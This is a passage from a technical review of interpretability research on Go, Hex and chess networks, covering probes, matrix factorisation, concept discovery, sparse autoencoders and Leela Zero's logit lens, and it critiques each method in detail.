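The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players between 1994 and 2016. Tomlin and colleagues collected 10,000 games, 9,524 of them on the full 19×19 board, with 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, they trained a linear probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contains the term.

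Researchers probed two convolutional Go networks. One learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached a solid amateur level. Its input has seven planes, six for the stones (divided by colour and number of liberties) and one for ko. The other, ELF OpenGo, is an open-source program that learned from self-play. Its 17 input planes include past positions but not liberties.

The measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the term than to a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The table shows some of the results, each from the layer where the probe did best:

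| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Enclosed empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | Requiring a reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |
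| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The researchers used two main controls. They fitted the same probes to 60 ordinary words, half of them the most frequent in the comments and half about as frequent as the Go terms. They also probed a copy of the imitation network with random weights. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained network than from the random one.

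Some of the individual scores are less trustworthy than this overall result. The three highest-scoring terms apply mostly to the opening, when few stones are on the board, and a weighted sum of the input planes can count stones. A probe could therefore do well on "fuseki" without using anything the network has computed. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, and in the self-play network only "pincer" scored higher. The researchers attribute this to correlations with Go concepts. The low-scoring terms "up" and "force" have everyday meanings, so many comments containing them have nothing to do with the Go concept. The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97, which suggests that the differences between terms depend more on how people use the words than on how either network works.

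The differences between the networks are small. Surprisingly, "atari" and "eye" are easier to predict from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network, even though the imitation network receives the number of liberties as input and ELF OpenGo has to compute it. Tomlin and colleagues mention the different inputs as a possible reason, but the liberty planes should have favoured the imitation network on these two terms. ELF OpenGo's much greater playing strength seems a better explanation.

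### Early patterns and late words

The team also wrote rules that let a program find four patterns on the board: walls, eyes, cuts and ladders. A wall, for example, is a line of four or more stones of one colour. Probes detected these patterns far more reliably than they predicted the 30 terms in comments. The average AUC for the patterns was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the terms. The patterns were easiest to detect in the early layers, while most terms were easiest to predict in the middle to late layers. In ELF OpenGo, the scores for the terms declined in the final layers, as did those for several chess concepts in AlphaZero.

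Tomlin and colleagues take the late peak as a sign that the networks form high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments. The probes may instead be picking up which part of the board the network is likely to play in. A program can easily find a wall on the board, but a probe for the word "wall" must also predict whether the commentator will mention it. Commentators tend to discuss whatever matters for the next move, and the late layers are where a network selects its move. Training probes on the network's move probabilities alone would help to distinguish the two explanations. If those probes predicted the terms equally well, there would be no need to assume abstractions.

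Ladders were by far the hardest of the four patterns to detect. Tomlin and colleagues connect this with Go programs' known trouble with ladders, and they report that their imitation network, in which ladders were harder to detect than in the other network, often played them badly. But their rule for labelling ladders uses only liberties: it marks a point if it is the last liberty of a friendly group and a stone there would give the group exactly two liberties. The outcome of the chase isn't part of the rule, so a stone on the far side of the board that decides whether the ladder works doesn't change the label. The low score is therefore weak evidence of whether either network can judge ladders.

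### Hex, and a network without convolutions

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom, and White by connecting the left edge to the right. Stones never move, there are no captures, and a game can't end in a draw. Here is a small board (B for Black, W for White) with White to move:

```
. . B . .
 W a b W W
  . B . . .
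   . B . . .
    . B . . .
```

Lovering and colleagues tested nine Hex concepts, most of them patterns that guarantee a connection. In a bridge, two black stones both touch the same two empty cells, so if White takes one cell, Black takes the other and the stones are connected. In a ladder escape, a stone already in the path of a chase along the edge lets the attacker break through. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the result, whichever player fills it, so a move there is wasted.

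Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had trained the agents with AlphaZero's method, but their networks are fully connected rather than convolutional. The board enters as one flat list, and each neuron in the first layer has a separate weight for every cell. The agent that Lovering and colleagues mainly studied has eight layers of 512 neurons and plays on a 9×9 board. Playing Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

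Such a network has no built-in information about which cells are adjacent, so it has to learn this. The researchers compared the first-layer weights of different cells and found that, by the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, each cell's weights were nearly always most similar to those of its true neighbours. A convolutional network has this information from the start, so the Hex study is good evidence about what self-play can teach a network but weak evidence about where or when a convolutional network would learn the same things. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* provides a little evidence from a network that does contain convolutions. Its attention maps for 19×19 Hex highlight the stones in a winning chain and leave out irrelevant ones, but these are selected illustrations without scores.

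### The Hex probes

Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept instead of using real games. A positive board contains the pattern somewhere among random enemy stones, while a negative board has the pattern's stones scattered.

The control uses scrambled boards, in which each cell's content is moved to another cell, in the same way on all boards. New probes are fitted with these boards as the network's input, and the reported score, selectivity, is probe accuracy on real boards minus probe accuracy on scrambled ones. Scrambling doesn't change the accuracy of a probe on the raw input, because each weight can move with its cell. On average, the same holds for probes on a fully connected network with random weights. Selectivity should therefore be about zero before training, which makes it a better control here than it would be for a convolutional network, where even random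 filters combine neighbouring cells.

Selectivity was high for most of the connecting patterns but low for ladders. Probes detected ladders well even on scrambled boards, perhaps because ladders occur only along the edges and have few possible locations.

Probes detected a concept best in the final layers when its pattern was already linked to both of the player's edges, so that using it would win the game, and in the middle layers when the pattern stood alone. The researchers suggest that a winning pattern requires information from more of the board, or that it affects the choice of move more directly. Another possibility is that the probe detects the network's forecast of who will win. A linked bridge means a certain win, and scattering its stones usually removes that certainty, so a probe could use the forecast to tell the boards apart.

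### Does it play as if it had the concept?

The behavioural tests use positions like the one in the diagram. The researchers placed a pattern on the board, linked it to the player's edges and then added enemy stones so that the opponent wins unless the player responds correctly. On the small board above, White plays a. Black must reply at b, or White will play there and complete the second row. The agent passes if it finds the right replies. Each concept had 100 such boards.

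The tests include a threat of losing because AlphaZero's training rewards a win equally whether it takes two moves or twenty. In one self-play position where Black already had a guaranteed connection, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. When the researchers removed the threat from their tests, the agent passed fewer of them, apparently because it chose slower ways to win.

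The probes and behavioural tests agree on the connecting patterns. By the end of training, probes could detect the concepts and the agent used them to win. But every test requires the agent to stop an opponent who is about to complete a chain, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent could pass many of them by blocking in general, without representing a bridge as a separate concept.

Probes and behavioural tests gave different results for dead cells in Hex. Probes could detect these cells, although less well than other concepts, but the fully trained agent still made useless moves in about 25% of the tests for dead and similar cells. The tests let the agent play on from a given board and count any move into a useless cell as a failure, even if the game is already decided and the move can't change the result. The failures therefore don't establish that the network ignores information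 it has. A fairer test would use positions in which a single wasted turn loses.

The study also doesn't compare probes and behaviour board by board. If the network relies on the information that a probe reads, it should tend to play badly on the boards where the probe is wrong. This would still be a correlation, but it would be more direct evidence than two high averages. Such averages can mislead. For models that generate board games move by move, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that a probe for the board state and the model's prediction of the next move depended on almost entirely separate directions in the same activations.

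Tomlin and colleagues' study has no similar tests, apart from the anecdote about ladders. Its strength is that its labels cover ideas that nobody could have set up on a synthetic board. The Hex method works only for concepts with an exact definition and a correct move. A concept such as "influence" has neither, so there is no obvious way to test whether a Go network uses it.

### Search first, network later

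Lovering and colleagues tracked behavioural test results and probe accuracy through training. The full agent, which uses tree search, began to pass the behavioural tests earlier than the network alone. Behaviour also began to improve before probe accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end of training. The researchers conclude that search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them.

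The order is plausible, but finding b in the diagram doesn't require a concept, because any other reply loses at once and a two-ply search will detect that. It's also hard to compare when the two measures first improve. The study defines the first improvement as a 5% rise over the baseline, and the share of tests passed may reach that threshold sooner than a probe's accuracy does, even if both reflect the same change in the network.

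Most of the improvement in behaviour came about halfway through training. Jones saved checkpoints at exponentially growing intervals, so if "halfway" refers to checkpoints, the improvement came much earlier when measured by compute. The chess probes improved after about 3% of the training steps, so the two improvements may be closer in timing than they appear.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, tested the absorption idea more directly. They trained small AlphaZero-style networks with 17 input planes to play Go and Gomoku (five in a row). During self-play, some of the agents had a tactical module that steered the search towards urgent moves, such as rescuing a group in atari. The module did not change the network's input. The researchers then switched it off and gave the agents positions that required such a defence. In Go, agents trained without the module found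 a correct move 0.6% of the time, and those trained with its strictest version did so 33.8% of the time. With the module switched on, both scored over 99%.

In Go, the probability that the network without search gave to correct tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24%, so it had learned to do part of what the search did. However, in a smaller Gomoku experiment, the advantage shrank from 17.3 percentage points on familiar kinds of threat to 1.3 on new ones, so the network had learned something closer to a set of shapes than to a rule. The players were very weak, with each Go agent trained on only about 1,300 self-play games, and longer training might have taught them something more general.

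### Go networks since 2022

Few studies have probed stronger Go networks in this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TReC*, still cite Tomlin and colleagues as their example of probing in Go. They examine KataGo's activations themselves, but without naming any concepts. They compute how each of two possible moves would change a layer's activations, then measure how similar the directions of the two changes are, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same).

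One study compared KataGo's activations for every candidate move in 680 positions with those for the move that a professional played. Similarity depended only weakly on the distance between the two moves, with a typical rank correlation of −0.19. In 68% of the positions, the most similar alternative was at least two points away from the professional's move. The activations evidently reflect more about a move than its location, but this measure doesn't identify what. Some of the similarity is unrelated to tactics, since every move also changes whose turn it is and shifts the history planes. Even a random legal move had an average similarity of 0.43.

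*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) produces named concepts, such as an estimate of territory based on nearby stones. But it looks for patterns that account for KataGo's scores and doesn't examine the network's layers.

A test by Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, would be a useful addition to probing. They built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone. The same move puts a group in atari in the first position but not in the second, where the group has an extra liberty. They gave the pairs to a language model they had trained on Tomlin and colleagues' annotated games. It classified both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs, and in 58.1% it labelled the move as atari both times. It seems to have reacted to groups with few liberties without counting the liberties exactly.

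The model reads the board as text, so its errors are not evidence about convolutional networks. But the same pairs, with the move played out, could be used to test whether a probe on a Go network detects atari or just crowded stones. ELF OpenGo would suit this test better than KataGo, because KataGo's input already includes a plane marking stones with a single liberty.

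## Unsupervised analysis: features found without naming them first

A probe can only find a concept that someone has defined in advance, so it will miss anything a network tracks that chess or Go players have no word for. McGrath and colleagues therefore added a second kind of analysis, in which a program searches the activations for patterns and people then try to interpret them. The hard part is interpreting the patterns correctly, because it is easy to think of a plausible meaning for a few shaded squares on a chessboard.

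### Compressing a block into 36 factors

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a large table of numbers by multiplying two smaller ones, none of which may contain negative entries. In this case, each row of the large table is a square of the board and each column is a channel. Here is an example with four squares, three channels and two factors:

```
Activations       Weights       Factors
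2 1 0             1 0           2 1 0
0 2 6       =     0 2     ×     0 1 3
2 2 3             1 1
0 0 0             0 0
```

The third square's activations (2, 2, 3) are the sum of the two factors, and the second square's are twice the second factor. A factor is a group of channels that tend to be active together in fixed proportions, and a weight measures how strongly that group is active on a given square. The method suits these networks because the ReLU at the end of each block leaves no negative activations. Because factors can only add and never cancel, one factor's weights are also easy to read when drawn on a chessboard, with darker squares for larger weights.

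McGrath and colleagues took the activations Z of 10,000 positions, a table of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each block, and searched for the weights Ω and factors F that minimise

‖Z − ΩF‖², with no negative entries in Ω or F.

They used 36 factors per block, which reduces a position from 16,384 activations to 64 × 36 = 2,304 weights in each block. They put all 720 factors from the twenty blocks online, with drawings for 50 randomly chosen positions.

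The factorisation handles each square separately, so unlike a linear probe, a factor can't combine evidence from different squares. If a factor's weights mark the squares that a distant bishop attacks, the network must already have carried information about the bishop to those squares.

One factor in the first block marks squares to which the player can move diagonally towards the upper right, up to three squares away. Factors in later blocks mark longer moves, and another series marks the opponent's diagonal moves. The restriction to one direction makes sense because a convolution needs separate weights for each direction. The gradual increase in range helps explain why probes for threats improve over the early blocks.

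The three-square limit matches the reach of the first convolution plus one block, but the paper is inconsistent about what "layer 1" contains. It counts each block as a layer, yet its formula for a block applies only from layer 2 onward, and a later passage describes layer 1 as the output of a single 3×3 convolution. That last description cannot be right, at least for the factorisation, because a single 3×3 convolution could not detect a bishop three squares away.

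A factor in the third block appears to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square. This would help the network judge exchanges, since their outcome depends largely on how many pieces each side can bring to the square. Three blocks can combine information from up to seven squares away, which is enough to include every long-range piece on the board. Another factor seems to show the player's possible moves, with darker squares for better ones. In one position it highlights d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended. This factor marks the squares where moves end, but AlphaZero's policy head lists moves under the squares where they start, so the network would still have to convert between the two.

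Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that activations may no longer line up with the squares they describe, or that the features may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. The method may also contribute, because it minimises squared error. It therefore favours whatever accounts for the most activation and could lose a weak signal that decides the move.

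The interpretations of the factors are less certain than the drawings make them look. The researchers report that their interpretations hold in most of the 50 positions, but they consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. The counting factor would be simple to test. A program could count the enemy pieces that reach each square, compare the counts with the factor's weights, and then add or remove an attacker to see whether the weight changes with the count. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues reduce the factorisation to a paragraph, leave the later factors unexplained and call for new techniques to understand the later blocks.

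### Which pieces go with an activation

McGrath and colleagues also examined activations one at a time, by measuring which pieces tend to be on the board when a given activation is high. For an activation z and an input number x, the covariance is

cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z]E[x],

where E stands for the average over positions, here 1.4 million from grandmaster games. The piece planes contain only zeros and ones. If a piece stands on a particular square in a share p of the positions, the formula therefore becomes

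cov(z, x) = p(1 − p) × (average z with the piece − average z without it).

The factor p(1 − p) lowers the covariance of rare pieces. If two pieces raise an activation by the same amount, but one stands on its square in half of all positions and the other in 1%, the first has about 25 times the covariance. The researchers drew all the pieces on one board and made each more opaque the higher its covariance, so a rare piece can be almost invisible even if the activation responds strongly to it.

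The drawings also leave out negative covariances. One first-layer activation on e4 covaries positively with pawns on d3, e3 and f3, and the researchers add that the two rows in front of these pawns are empty. Readers can't confirm this from the drawing alone, because a square is blank whether a piece there lowers the activation or has no effect.

The drawings for the first fifteen channels on e4 mostly show small groups of pieces on e4 and the squares around it. In discussing them, the paper describes layer 1 as following one convolution and expects only 3×3 patterns. But the factors imply that the layer also includes a block, and local patterns would be likely in that case too.

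A few activations respond to how a piece moves. Two of them are high when either a bishop or a queen stands on a particular square, and another two when an enemy rook or queen stands on e5. A fifth combines a diagonal mover on d5 with a straight-line mover on e3. The input has separate planes for bishops, rooks and queens but none for "moves diagonally", so the network has formed this category itself. A single filter can do this by giving the bishop and queen planes similar weights.

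These are the first five such cases on e4, and all occur among the first 92 channels. A rough calculation suggests this is more than chance. A filter has 108 weights for the pieces of the current position, one for each combination of twelve planes and nine squares. If its two largest weights fell at random, they would pair a queen with a bishop or rook of the same colour on the same square in about one channel out of 160. The team examined only the fully trained network, so there is no direct comparison with a random one. The detectors also register only where a piece stands and how it can move. Checking whether its path is clear takes a further computation, of the kind that the factor for diagonal moves seems to reflect.

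Two activations on e4 show what can happen to a feature as it passes through the network. The one in channel 10 is associated with opposing central pawns in both layer 1 and layer 20. McGrath and colleagues point out that the policy head needs information about where the pieces are to favour legal moves, so it is useful to carry that information through the whole network. Skip connections make this easy, and the Go network Leela Zero also has persistent channels.

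Activation in channel 8 at first coincides with an enemy bishop on a light central square, later with an enemy pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3, which attacks e4. The channel may have shifted from tracking what stands on e4 to tracking what can capture there, but this is a guess based on a series of pictures.

Covariance becomes less informative with depth because it relates an activation to only one piece at a time. For example, an activation might be 1 when exactly one of two pieces is present and 0 otherwise. If each piece is present in half of all positions, independently of the other, the average activation is ½ with or without either piece. Both covariances are then zero, even though the activation depends entirely on those two pieces. Late activations probably depend on many such combinations. The paper also doesn't include counts of the channels that persist and those that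 change, so the two examples show only that both kinds exist.

### Concepts from the lines that a search prefers

Factors and covariances describe single positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts behind plans, which unfold over several moves, and especially for concepts that human players don't have. The article's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes several of the experiments in more detail.

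The method starts from AlphaZero's tree search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of moves and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those at the same depth in a rejected line. The researchers look for a list of weights v, the concept vector, that minimises

Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t.

The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, so it must be at least as large for the preferred line as for the rejected line at every step. When a plan aims to avoid something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They use several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, and they discard pairs of lines with similar search scores, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. Minimising the sum keeps most of the weights at zero, as in the chess probes.

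The useless vector v = 0 satisfies every inequality in the formula as printed, so the program presumably requires some minimum difference between the lines. Even then, finding a vector is weak evidence that the preferred line has a theme. The last block outputs 16,384 activations, and with that many adjustable weights, some vector will nearly always satisfy a few dozen inequalities, whether or not the line has a theme. Most of the evidence must therefore come from how the researchers select among the vectors.

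The search began with positions where AlphaZero chose a different move from an earlier version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker. With that rating gap, the stronger player scores about 61% of the points. Choosing these positions restricts the search to what the network learned late in training.

The first filter is teachability. For each vector, the team collected other positions in which the preferred line satisfies the same inequalities, and called them prototypes. The student was the latest training checkpoint that chose the same move as the final network in less than 20% of these positions. The team trained it on some of the prototypes to imitate the final network's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

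As a control, other students were trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved much less on the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the students trained on prototypes agreed with the final network about as often as checkpoints with 10,000 to 250,000 additional steps of self-play. But they also did better than the controls on random positions, so part of the benefit seems to come from the prototypes being good training material in general rather than from the specific concept.

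The second filter is novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and derived a set of basic directions in activation space from each. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions, a combination of AlphaZero's reproduced its vector more accurately than a combination of the same number of human ones. This removed another 27.1% and left fewer than one in fifty of the original vectors.

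This filter depends on AlphaZero's games containing something that human games lack. As evidence, the team found that the activations after the last block span 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, while the inputs span almost the same number (728 and 730). But directions correspond only loosely to concepts. A direction counts in full even if the activations barely vary along it, and AlphaZero's games may differ from human ones in ways that have nothing to do with good play. Because the test compares games rather than ideas, a plan that grandmasters understand but seldom get to play could also pass as new.

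The preprint checks the optimisation on labelled concepts, where the correct answer is known. On held-out data, after the last block, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a puzzle collection and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms. Ten examples were often enough for the concept of a particular piece being present.

The researchers also tested whether such vectors affect AlphaZero's moves. They mixed a vector into the activations z according to

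z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where α sets the strength of the change and β, which they set to 0.01, the relative size of the added vector. With suitable values of α, the network solved more of the puzzles on the corresponding theme, and the gain was largest for vectors that had done well on held-out data. This is evidence that the network uses these directions. But the formula also shrinks the original activations, by far more than it adds, so a comparison with random vectors would make the result clearer. And the test covers known strategic themes, not the new concepts that the method is meant to discover.

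### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, whom Schut and colleagues describe as current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts that had passed the filters. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first attempted the puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and calculations, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

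| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The article reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, but its counts give 9. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

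The article gives the average gain per concept as 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Gains and losses come in whole puzzles, so with eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error can't be much below 0.3, even if the changes are as similar as possible. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero. The result is weaker still if we count only the direction of the changes, because at least eight rises out of ten would occur about 5% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

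The improvement is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The grandmasters had just seen a dozen or more positions in which AlphaZero rejected the natural move, so they may have learned to distrust natural moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. But the grandmasters had no control group like the student networks trained on random positions. Testing another group that had studied AlphaZero's moves in equally difficult but unrelated positions would show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

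Results from four grandmasters also can't show how well other strong players would learn, or which concepts are easy to teach. Different players mostly received different concepts, and a rise from one correct answer out of four to two may be luck. The scoring may also miss some learning, since the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another.

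In one puzzle on the most fully described concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking the pawn move h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards.

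Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for strategic and preventive purposes, but they concede that it is "not immediately clear what the exact commonality between these examples is". They computed its connections with labelled concepts and found links to space and recaptures, but these are too general to explain the moves. The vector may represent a single unnamed idea, or it may combine several familiar ideas that happen to satisfy the same inequalities. Solving more puzzles correctly would be consistent with either explanation.

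### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a newer tool for the same job as matrix factorisation, and researchers use it widely on language models. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations h as a list of features f and then reconstructs h from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ. The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder describes each input with only a few. In total, there can be many more features than entries in h. This avoids the main restriction of the chess factorisation, which had only 36 factors to describe everything in a block.

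*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applies sparse autoencoders to a convolutional network from Leela Chess Zero. It adapts Schut and colleagues' comparison of preferred and rejected lines. Each autoencoder input combines the network's activations for the starting position with those for a later position in one of the lines. Training pushes some features to be the same for both lines and others to be active for only one. The second group is meant to capture what distinguishes a good plan.

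Poupart's checks offer little support for this hope. A linear probe used the features to predict whether a position came from the preferred line. Of the positions it assigned to that line, 57.5% were correct using the features meant to distinguish the lines, 54% using the shared features and 58% using both. Guessing would get 50% if both kinds of position are equally common. Of the shared features, 153 were almost never active, and some of the others responded only to particular lines, like entries in a lookup table.

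Poupart shows two features as examples and says they are cherry-picked. One seems to concern the safety of pieces. It marks the king, a safe square for it and the path to that square. The other seems to mark squares where a rook can make a threat, such as giving check or capturing a knight. Some features have a different meaning for White and Black, which Poupart attributes to the program turning the board when Black is to move.

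A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no sparse autoencoders trained on convolutional game networks. Recent studies of board games apply them to transformers. Jiao and colleagues trained one on each of the two transformer blocks at the end of Maia-2, but not on the convolutions before them. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features for 1,024 activations. They also scored the features against 93 labelled chess concepts, because an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the individual features mean anything in chess.

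Board games are useful for this kind of check because a program can compute the true state of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained autoencoders on language models of chess and Othello, at a depth where linear probes had already read many properties of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, also measures how much of the model's performance remains when reconstructed activations replace the real ones. A score of 1 means the model predicts moves as well as it does with the real activations, and 0 means it does no better than with the activations set to zero.

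The same test would be easy to apply to McGrath and colleagues' 36 factors by feeding ΩF instead of Z into AlphaZero's later blocks. If the network still chose the same moves, the factors would contain most of what matters for its play. If its moves became much worse, the unexplained part of the network would be larger than the list of unexplained factors suggests.

### Stone patterns in KataGo's forecasts

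Another approach ignores the channels and looks for patterns in how the output depends on the stones. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, did this for KataGo's forecast of the result. They converted White's winning probability p into a score, v = log(p/(1 − p)), then removed stones from the board in every possible combination and recorded how the score changed.

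For two stones, the interaction is

I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

Suppose the score is 0 without the stones, 0.2 with the first, 0.3 with the second and 1.5 with both. The interaction is then 1.0, the amount by which the pair is worth more than its two stones separately. For a larger set S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets T:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T).

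Such a pattern has its effect only if all its stones are present. Zhou and colleagues add a second type that has its effect if any one of its stones is present, as when either of two stones would break a ladder.

The number of boards doubles with every stone, so the researchers selected ten stones in each position, five of each colour, and left the others in place, which gave 1,024 boards. In the first version of the method, 80–85% of the possible patterns had a negligible effect. In a revised version, tested on 50 positions, more than 90% did. Around 100 to 250 patterns were enough to approximate KataGo's score for a position and all versions of it with stones removed.

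With 1,024 boards and 1,024 possible patterns, the formula can reproduce any list of scores exactly, even a random one, so the close approximation is not very impressive. The more important finding is that few patterns matter, but this is partly a result of the method. It divides the score between the two types of pattern in whatever way makes the effects sparsest, and it allows small adjustments to the scores for the same purpose. Applying the method to an untrained network would show how much of the sparsity comes from what KataGo has learned.

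Removing stones also creates boards unlike those in real games, where both sides have about the same number. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the score levels off when one side has many more stones than the other, which produced complicated patterns of many stones. The revised version corrects for the imbalance by subtracting the average score at each level of imbalance, but a board with a gap in the middle of a fight is still unusual for the network.

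Guided by professional Go players who co-wrote the paper, the researchers selected 50 groups of stones that recur in many patterns and calculated how much each contributed to the score. The players agreed with some of the results. In one game, for example, adding a particular white stone to a group lowers the group's value for White, and the players also consider that stone a wasted move. Other results confused them. One group of three stones favours White by 1.00, while another group that shares two of those stones favours Black by 1.15.

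Zhou and colleagues hope that people can learn new shapes from such cases. The shapes may be new knowledge, but they may also be side effects of the unusual boards or of the choice of ten stones. Nobody has tested whether players improve by studying them. The method shows that KataGo's forecast depends on certain stones in combination, but not whether any channel inside the network represents that combination.

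### A territory-like channel

In late 2017, before writing KataGo, David Wu was training small Go networks to predict the next move in human games. Drawings of the activations just before a global pooling step showed what a Go player would recognise as territory, a map of which side is likely to own each part of the board.

This network trained only on positions and the moves people played in them, without results or scores, so a map of territory must have been useful for predicting moves. It could help in at least two ways. Players rarely put stones in settled areas, which makes many moves unlikely. The pooling step also averages the map over the board, and this average indicates who is ahead, which affects how people play.

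Wu sees this as an intuitive reason why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one network for both moves and results. A network that learns to predict moves also develops the main ingredient of a basic forecast of the result, so the value head doesn't have to learn from scratch.

The evidence is a set of drawings from one small network, with no measurement of how closely the channel matches the final ownership of each point. Finished games would make this easy to measure. A second test could erase the channel and check whether the network starts to suggest moves inside settled territory. KataGo would be a poor choice for a replication because its training includes predicting who will own each point, so a territory channel there would not be surprising.

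## Intervening on a Go network: how Leela Zero judges ladders

Nobody has erased the territory channel in Wu's network to see whether its moves change. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, ran tests of this kind on Leela Zero, the open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Du mainly wanted to know how the network accounts for a ladder breaker, a defending stone in the path of the chase.

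Du used the largest version of the network, which has 40 blocks, 256 channels and 47 million weights, and studied it without the tree search. The blocks are numbered from 0, so block 4 is the fifth. KataGo is probably stronger, but its input includes the outcome of ladders, whereas Leela Zero has to compute it from the stones. Du did the work as an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published it as a forum post.

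### A policy from every block

The policy head takes 256 channels as input, and every block outputs 256 channels, so a researcher can attach the head to any block and see which moves it favours. This amounts to setting g to zero in all the later blocks, so that they leave their input unchanged. Researchers who study language models call this technique the logit lens. (A logit is a score that the network has not yet converted into a probability.)

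The shape of the position is recognisable even after block 0. On the two boards that Du shows, the highest scores after block 10 fall on nearly the same moves as at the end. But these early policies are noisy, and they don't closely resemble the final one until after block 30. Du measured the difference on 50 positions from real games, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities p and q:

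Σ p log(p/q).

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the full network gives two moves 80% and 20%, and an early block gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.19.

The policy head was trained only on the last block's output. If it produces sensible moves from an earlier block's output, that block must already use the channels and board points in much the same way as the last one.

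In Leela Chess Zero's transformer, Sandmann and colleagues found that each layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers. The probabilities are about as spread out in early layers as in late ones, so the network reorders the moves instead of gradually concentrating probability on a few. Leela Zero may settle on its main candidate moves earlier, but Du's evidence for this is two example boards.

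### Channels that keep their meaning

Some of Leela Zero's channels hold the positions of one player's stones from the first block to the last. Most channels keep their role for many blocks, but some change partway through. A block can clear a channel by adding a large negative number, so that later blocks can use the channel for something else. For example, if an activation is 3 and the block adds −10, the sum is −7, which the ReLU turns into 0.

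Channel 166 resembles the final policy. After block 0 it is active only on empty points and already roughly matches the moves the network will favour. To quantify the resemblance, Du treated the channel's activations as logits and rescaled them at each block to match the final policy as closely as possible. To check that the rescaling alone didn't produce the match, Du did the same with the average of all the channels. A channel that simply marks empty points would have been a stricter comparison. The network rarely favours an occupied point, so such a channel would also fit the policy fairly well.

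### Passing and the top edge

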